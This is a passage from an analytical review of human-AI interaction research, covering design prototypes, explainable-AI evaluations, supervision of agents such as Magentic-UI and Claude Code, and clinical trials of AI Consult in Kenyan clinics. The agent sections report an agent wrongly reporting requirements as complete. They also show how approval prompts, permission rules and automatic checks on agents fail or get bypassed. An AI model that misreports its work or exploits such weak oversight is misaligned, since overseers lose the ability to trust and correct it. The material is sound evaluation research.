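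People therefore took 27% longer to produce designs that two outside experts rated no better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' scale was too coarse to detect subtle improvements, and that exploring may have left less time for polishing. Both explanations are plausible, since participants had at most 25 minutes per design. A restaurant owner might be happy to spend three extra minutes looking at alternatives, but a company that wants menu pages made faster or better has no reason yet to choose UI Remix.

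The evidence about the source information is even weaker. Seventeen participants looked at it. Six said high ratings made them more inclined to trust or adopt a design, and seven, including one of those six, said the information didn't much influence their decisions. None of the questionnaire's nine statements mentioned trust. The comparison version had neither the source information nor the gallery, so the study can't separate the effect of the information from that of the examples. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing the same gallery with and without the information.

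### Breakpoints in a research draft

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies on one question, so researchers writing one have to keep track of what each study supports. *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a writing program for this work called Research IDE, named after the programs in which software developers write and test code. Developers use a breakpoint to pause a program at a chosen line and inspect it. In Research IDE, researchers place a breakpoint at a claim in their draft to send an AI system to look for evidence. The name is slightly misleading, because the breakpoint doesn't pause an AI system that is already working.

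One agent breaks the claim into questions, a second searches the papers, a third compares the findings and a fourth presents them in a sidebar. Green marks supporting evidence, orange marks sceptical evidence and red marks opposing evidence. Researchers can restrict the search to certain papers, define their own categories and watch the agents' reasoning. The principle is that researchers should write their own arguments and use AI to test claims.

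Eight researchers used the program for seven days on writing they were already doing, a much more realistic setting than a made-up task such as designing a hamburger menu. They set 105 breakpoints, or about 13 each, and the system recorded labels for 548 papers. In a workshop afterwards, they praised the links from breakpoints to the original passages but disagreed about how much writing to delegate. When the group discussed a feature that would generate a sentence whenever someone dragged a paper into the draft, one participant objected, "I must write the verbs myself," while another liked the efficiency.

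The study had no comparison group and didn't measure time or the quality of the writing. Most importantly, it doesn't report whether the labels were correct. A contradicting paper marked green would make a false claim look well supported. For the exploratory task of sorting papers into categories, most participants would accept 70 to 80% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, about 110 of the 548 evidence labels would be wrong.

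Cheng and colleagues also report that participants moved from passive searching towards trying to disprove their own claims. That change would be valuable, but the breakpoint count can't show that it happened. The evidence would need to include how people searched before, how many labels were red and how often someone revised a claim. A researcher could also use the feature to collect support from a few favourite papers.

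### The explanation people preferred

All three studies rely heavily on participants' opinions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such opinions predict how well people perform. They also tested a common shortcut, the proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves.

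Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people gave their own answer, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

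| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

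People's preference reversed when the task changed, so a team that tested only predictions would have picked the explanation that most people liked less when making decisions. Relying on preferences from the decision task would have had a different problem, because the explanation people preferred there helped them less when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains both results. People found the ingredient lists more demanding. They had to work through the lists to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they could skip that work and accept the recommendation.

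Ratings did match performance in one respect. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, and they also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because the AI was usually right. Choosing the preferred one would have done little harm on average, but that harm would have fallen mostly in cases where the AI was wrong and people needed to disagree with it. Even the more realistic task was an online quiz about photographs, so wrong answers didn't affect anyone's diet.

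The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also asked 11 other people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. This is awkward for designers, who often test prototypes by asking people to think aloud.

### Ratings that were too high or too low

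*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives some independent support. Students rated explanations of a model's predictions out of 7, then predicted what the model would do with a slightly altered input. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. For movie reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range includes zero but also some useful improvements, and Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown there is no association.

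The most realistic test had professionals do their usual task. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) asked three fraud analysts to review real online purchases, 500 for each type of display. With only a risk score, the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions. With three standard kinds of explanation, this rose to between 27% and 36%, and they rated the information more highly. Their decisions didn't improve significantly, and the average time per purchase rose from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67.

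The researchers also tried explanations made of random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp. The analysts rated these much lower, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations. They could recognise a bad explanation, but their ratings didn't show whether explanations improved their work, because even the good ones didn't help. With only three analysts, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it gives a company little reason to accept the extra seconds.

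In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations appeared to improve accuracy. That experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest purchases, although only 15% of the purchases analysts review are fraudulent, and it counted every error equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share and calculated how much revenue the errors would cost. The contrast suggests that objective measures can mislead too, if they don't match the purpose of the work.

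Ratings can also make a useful feature look bad. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to write a professional text with either an ordinary AI assistant or one that first had them specify their goals and break down the task. People who did the extra steps wrote better texts, and still did so on a second task without those steps, but they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. LegoUI also settles decisions before the model produces anything, so it might well improve people's designs, but its ratings can't show whether it does.

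People's impressions of speed can also be unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 developers who expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still estimated afterwards that it had made them faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. LegoUI's participants may have been right when they agreed that Bolt could help them finish a design quickly, but confirming that would require timing the work.

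### What to ask users

Despite these results, researchers still have reason to ask for opinions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) gives two possible explanations for earlier mismatches. People's reports may generally differ from their behaviour, or researchers may have asked about the wrong thing. Trust and helpfulness are only loosely related to whether someone can anticipate what a system will do. The paper recommends asking users directly about how well they can anticipate it, alongside an objective test. This could well improve the match between ratings and understanding, but it wouldn't help with the fraud analysts, whose decisions didn't change when they had good information.

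People may also rate AI products highly because they expect AI to help. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested this with sham AI support for a mouse-pointing task. Participants expected to perform better with it, but their ratings after the task were no different. So people's ratings after using a product may reflect more than their expectations, at least for a simple task where they can feel how well they are doing.

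*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds little agreement on which measures to use, so the alternatives to ratings aren't settled either. It also notes that adding ratings to objective measures doesn't necessarily improve predictions of reliance, since people can strongly trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

Ratings are most believable when they describe the user's own experience. Kewenig and colleagues' participants probably did find the extra steps demanding, and UI Remix users probably did feel freer to explore. Such feelings affect whether people keep using a tool, so good ratings are decent evidence that people would try a prototype again. They are weak evidence that it saves time, improves quality or helps people catch errors, any of which could be the reason for buying it.

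### What an early prototype is for

It may be unfair to expect measured benefits from a prototype. Cheng and colleagues call Research IDE a "technology probe", a working system that researchers give to people to learn what they need. It served this purpose well, showing that some participants wanted the evidence next to their draft, while others wanted to check everything at once in a separate window. Researchers didn't need a control group to learn this, and timing the participants would not have revealed it.

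Realistic experiments also take time and effort. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) acknowledges this but still recommends "application-grounded evaluation", in which real people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Buçinca and colleagues accept that demanding such tests for every new idea could slow innovation, and they hope for quicker, easier methods that predict the same results.

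This is a good defence of building a prototype and asking people about it, as long as the conclusions are about what people need. It doesn't cover the claim that Research IDE made researchers more willing to disprove their own ideas, because that is about an effect. Measurement also doesn't always take much work. UI Remix was an early prototype too, and its team needed only a record of how long people took and two experts to review 48 screens. These measurements showed that people took longer to produce designs of about the same quality. Without them, the study would have reported only that people explored more and felt better supported.

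## Plans, approvals and interruptions in AI agents

LegoUI's users approved a list of design decisions and then waited for one page, whereas an agent may work for an hour, visiting dozens of websites and changing files. Having to approve every step takes up the time the agent was meant to save, but a user who approves nothing may find out only at the end, or never, that an early mistake spoiled all the work that followed.

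In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, which is how most agents worked. But one also said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". When a result was wrong, people usually confirmed that there was a mistake, traced it through the agent's log, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimize the average time this process takes. It extends LookOut's reasoning about a single action to a long series of actions.

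A simplified version shows why the timing matters (the numbers are illustrative). Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. A check takes the user two minutes and catches any mistake, and the agent then redoes everything since the previous check. If the user checks after every *k* steps, there are 20 / *k* blocks of work. Each attempt at a block takes *k* + 2 minutes, and a block needs 1 / 0.95^*k* attempts on average. The expected time is therefore:

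(20 / *k*) × (*k* + 2) / 0.95^*k*

| Expected minutes | Check every step | Check every 5 steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets 95% of steps right | 63 | 36 | 61 |
| Agent gets 99% of steps right | 61 | 29 | 27 |

With the less reliable agent, checking every five steps takes little more than half as long as either extreme. With the more reliable agent, checking once at the end is the fastest of the three. So a checking schedule that suits one model may waste time with its successor.

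Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people, who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checks during the task cut average completion time by about 14% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the checks during the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as "check every five steps".

The arithmetic assumes the agent can redo a bad step, which isn't true of a payment or a sent email. It also assumes people notice mistakes when they check, and much of the evidence on agents suggests people often miss them.

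### Six patterns in agent interfaces

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. It identifies six patterns among the features that let people follow and steer an agent.

| Pattern | What it offers the user | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record of what the agent does and why | The stated reasons may not match how the model reached its decision, and a long record overwhelms people |
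| Control transfer | Ways to pause the agent or take over its work | The agent may be halfway through an action when the user stops it |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent needs direct supervision and collects less information | People can sit in front of a screen without paying attention |
| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, or can switch off safeguards |
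| Editable memory | A way to see, correct or delete what the agent has stored | Companies can hide the option deep in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a closed-off environment, and whether the barrier is intact | Nobody has settled how to measure whether it is intact |

Feng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such features, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They would start with the features that companies have the least reason to build. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few show whether the agent's sandbox is still working.

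The survey shows what designers build but not whether it helps. A system that combines several of these patterns and that researchers have tried out on people is more useful for answering that question.

### How Magentic-UI shares control

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype that Microsoft built to study how people and agents work together. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The user sees a chat on one side of the screen and the agent's live browser on the other.

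Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question, such as where the shuttle should pick them up. It then writes a plan in plain English. The employee can edit the steps or ask for changes in the chat, such as using the right booking site. The agent does nothing until they accept the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible but harder for most people to read. The plain-English plans are quite coarse, with a median of only two steps on three of the four benchmarks the team used. Accepting a plan like "find the papers, then make a spreadsheet" leaves nearly all the decisions to the agent.

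Once the work starts, the employee can pause it, click on a different seat in the agent's browser and hand control back. The Orchestrator can also hand control to the user, because it treats the user as another agent that it can assign a step to. The team instructed it to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. They settled on this wording by trying the system out, since there were no data on when to interrupt. LookOut decided whether to ask by comparing a probability with a threshold, whereas Magentic-UI's decision depends on how a language model interprets a paragraph of text.

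A feature called the action guard determines whether the employee has to approve each action before it happens. Developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe", because the button could open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model judges each case. The employee is therefore interrupted for the actions that are least likely to be reversible, in line with Zhu and colleagues' advice that an agent's autonomy should vary with the risk.

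At the end, Magentic-UI displays its answer and any files it has made. The employee can open the record of each step, look at screenshots or ask follow-up questions to check that the agent booked the right shuttle.

### Simulated users and real ones

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a language model simulating the user. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing and work with files. The simulated user commented on the plan and provided help when the system requested it. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

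| | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| User played by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User played by GPT-4o with notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The scores are out of date, since these models date from 2024 and early 2025. The gain from adding a user could still matter for newer agents, but the test overstates it. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agents produced none, which happened in 18% of tasks in the version with notes. Those notes included a human-written solution, often with the answer in it. The gain was about 22 percentage points, so much of it may have come from the user answering the questions rather than from better work by the agents.

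The researchers call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in without being asked. That would be right for an attentive person who knows the subject. A language model that plays the user reads the whole plan and doesn't get bored, so it can't show whether people would notice a mistake that nobody had pointed out, or how much time and patience supervision would take.

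Twelve people who already knew about agents then spent an hour with Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The system averaged about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine participants found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently, and the most common complaint was that it was slow.

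Participants valued the shared plan, mostly as a place to state their own preferences. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted not only to accept or reject an action but also to tell the agent what to do instead. Adding this option would be an easy improvement, since a rejection alone gives the agent little information about what the user wants.

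These ratings don't measure whether the results were correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) also counted the errors in the same sessions. They found that 16 of the 31 completed attempts had a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipes and ten of 12 for the aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

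Everyone in the study could edit the plan, pause the agent and take over the browser, but these controls were little use to people who hadn't spotted the problem.

### Checking finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make mistakes easier to spot. They showed three kinds of summary of the agent's work to another group of 12 people, some of whom had been in the earlier sessions. People identified 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The flowchart may still have scored lowest because it shows the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable.

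The final design combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant text or screenshot. The display also listed assumptions the agent had made. Twelve new participants each judged eight results from a GPT-5 agent, four with this design and four with Magentic-UI's usual record. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the table are inferred from the published averages.

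| | Usual record | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average seconds to catch a wrong result | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with both designs. With the new design, they caught them about 40 seconds sooner but were more confident when they missed one. The group was small, so these differences are uncertain.

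The green ticks may have partly contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. A real product that generated its checklist from the agent's log would have the same problem. One alternative worth testing is a checklist that a separate system fills in by looking at the websites itself.

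Software developers don't seem to check much more thoroughly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than their ability to correct them.

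### When editing the plan made things worse

Even an attentive user can make an agent's work worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people were randomly assigned to one of four versions of an assistant. One version let people edit the assistant's plan before it started, one let them correct each action as it went along, one allowed both, and one allowed neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulated environment. The table shows how often the assistant's actions produced the correct result.

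| Task | Neither | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

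The averages don't differ significantly, but some tasks show clear effects. In the currency task, the plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The task was bound to fail unless somebody split that step. Editing the plan therefore helped, although nearly nine in ten people who could edit it still got a wrong result.

The plan for the trip was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't fix that, whereas supervising the assistant's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. People who approve a plan and then leave the product to run unattended would miss this kind of mistake.

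Letting people edit the plan did the clearest harm in the alarm task, where the original plan was correct and editing cut the success rate from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, people deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed", so some people may have deleted details that the assistant needed. A warning about what a deletion would change might have prevented this, and participants asked for an undo button.

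On the three tasks with flawed plans, editing the plan also made no significant difference to whether people trusted it appropriately. On each task, at most 27% of any group either correctly distrusted the plan or repaired it and trusted the result. People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Editing plans could do harm more often as agents improve, because more of the plans will be right before anyone edits them. But a better agent might question a bad edit or work around it.

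The tasks in He and colleagues' experiment also left out the main reason people gave for editing plans in Magentic-UI, which was to add their own preferences. Participants had none to add because the researchers had fixed the correct result in advance. Somebody planning a real holiday knows things that the agent doesn't. The experiment is a good reason not to make people rewrite technical steps, but it is weak evidence against asking them what they want.

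### What people approve at work

Participants in these studies knew that researchers were watching, but logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. For most of its history, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

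Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

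Anthropic attributes the pattern to experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. However, people who have switched off approvals have fewer other ways to intervene, so they might interrupt more even if they were watching less closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The logs record interruptions but not the mistakes people missed.

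The agent also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study had wanted more questions of this kind, preferably all at once. People can also answer such questions without reading the log.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take some other action, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with one of many commands they are asked to approve in a day. However, most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless, and rejecting a plan may just be the usual way to ask for a different one.

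By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also reduced the number of requests they saw by writing a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. Custom rules are one of Feng and colleagues' six patterns of user control, but users who wrote rules this broad gave up most of their control.

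To find out whether people read approval requests, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through the session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be much higher than the study found for this to be effective oversight.

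An automatic check replaced most of the approval requests and became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It allows actions that look safe and blocks the rest, so the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, manual approval returns. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to switch it on, so they may have been more productive anyway, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

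Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They will see far fewer approval requests, which should help if fatigue is the main problem. But even early in the session, when the testers had seen few requests, about five in six approved the dangerous command. So even rare requests will probably have to explain what could go wrong, in words that make people stop and read them.

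## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: from better notes to patient outcomes

In AI Consult, a clinician examines the patient and decides what to do, and a language model checks the clinician's notes for mistakes. This reverses the roles in programming with an agent, where the software acts and a person checks it. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into the electronic record that its clinicians fill in during visits. In one large trial, researchers phoned the patients afterwards, so this case has results for end outcomes, the last of the five levels of measurement.

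Most visits at Penda are with clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a specialist to ask. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a real visit in which a clinician ordered a blood test and a throat test, and recorded a diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis. The blood test also showed anaemia, which the diagnosis left out. AI Consult displayed a message pointing out the omission and recommending a search for the cause of the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

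The check runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. The software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A long prompt contains information about Kenyan guidelines and Penda's clinics, along with examples of problems of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

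| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the diagnosis or prescription, in which case the model checks the notes again, or carry on as planned. AI Consult can't order tests or prescribe drugs.

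*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's team adjusted the wording of the prompt until clinicians found the alerts acceptable, whereas LookOut's designer had a formula for when to interrupt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but these triggered so many alerts that the team relaxed the rule. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too drastically.

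The team also needed several attempts to get the timing right. They first considered running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The green tick also solves a timing problem, because without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

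The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, required clinicians to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians used it only for complex cases, and others skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues advise against relying on clinicians to ask for feedback, because the overconfident ones won't.

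Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used this version. In 62% of them, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Yet 99.5% of the ratings clinicians gave the tool during those eight months were positive, according to Obong'o and colleagues.

The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 7.8% of visits, most often because it recommended an inappropriate drug or missed an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of this harmful advice, but on only 22% of the advice that could have removed a risk. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice. In many of the cases that reviewers considered most serious, the tool had failed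 to flag a mistake that was already in the notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but they had to change something to follow good advice. Both figures may partly reflect a habit of leaving notes as they are.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit. Clinicians can no longer choose when to receive advice, but they can still reject it.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

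Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the same model checked the notes and stored its responses without displaying anything. This "shadow mode" let the team see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

The team's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at the last check. In the first weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the pop-ups were having little effect. This was partly because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and alerts didn't always appear. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

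From March, experienced colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had helped. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other group. The clinicians with the worst rates didn't improve, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had generally lost interest.

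The rate has the same weakness as the override rate in the loan example, because it counts rightly rejecting a mistaken alert the same as ignoring a correct one. Mistaken alerts do occur, and one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections despite having noted that the patient vomited everything. Ranking clinicians by this rate probably made them take alerts more seriously, but it also gave them a reason to comply with alerts they disagreed with.

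### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues then compared the two groups, reporting 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The group sizes in the paper, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without it, add up to only 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives the first group as 20,859, which makes the total 39,849, so the headline figure probably comes from two swapped digits in that group's size.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing that the study involved AI. The main results cover the period from March, after the coaching began.

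| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. They found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found one in about half of visits with it. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect, which is only somewhat better than that of the specialists in the Farsight study. Their disagreement adds noise to the results but doesn't favour either group.

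A more serious problem is that the reviewing physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer will count this as an omission, and an alert can correct the note without changing the patient's care. This probably helps explain why history-taking errors fell the most. Better documentation can't explain everything, though, since inappropriate prescriptions also became less common, and prescribing is part of the care itself.

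Along with the improvement, clinicians spent more time on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time was in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the model's feedback.

AI Consult showed no clear benefit to patients. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable sign of the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

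OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there, and most of the others worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the error rates, but the company sells the model and so has an interest in a good result.

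### A trial that followed the patients

The trial that followed was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

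The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted and rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

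| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | – | – | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | – |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
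| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with AI Consult. For instance, if 60% of treatment plans were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 72% were appropriate with it.

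The notes therefore improved by a useful amount, and visits took hardly any longer, compared with three extra minutes in the earlier study. Perhaps clinicians had got used to the tool, or were under less pressure to act on alerts. The trial added no incentives to use it.

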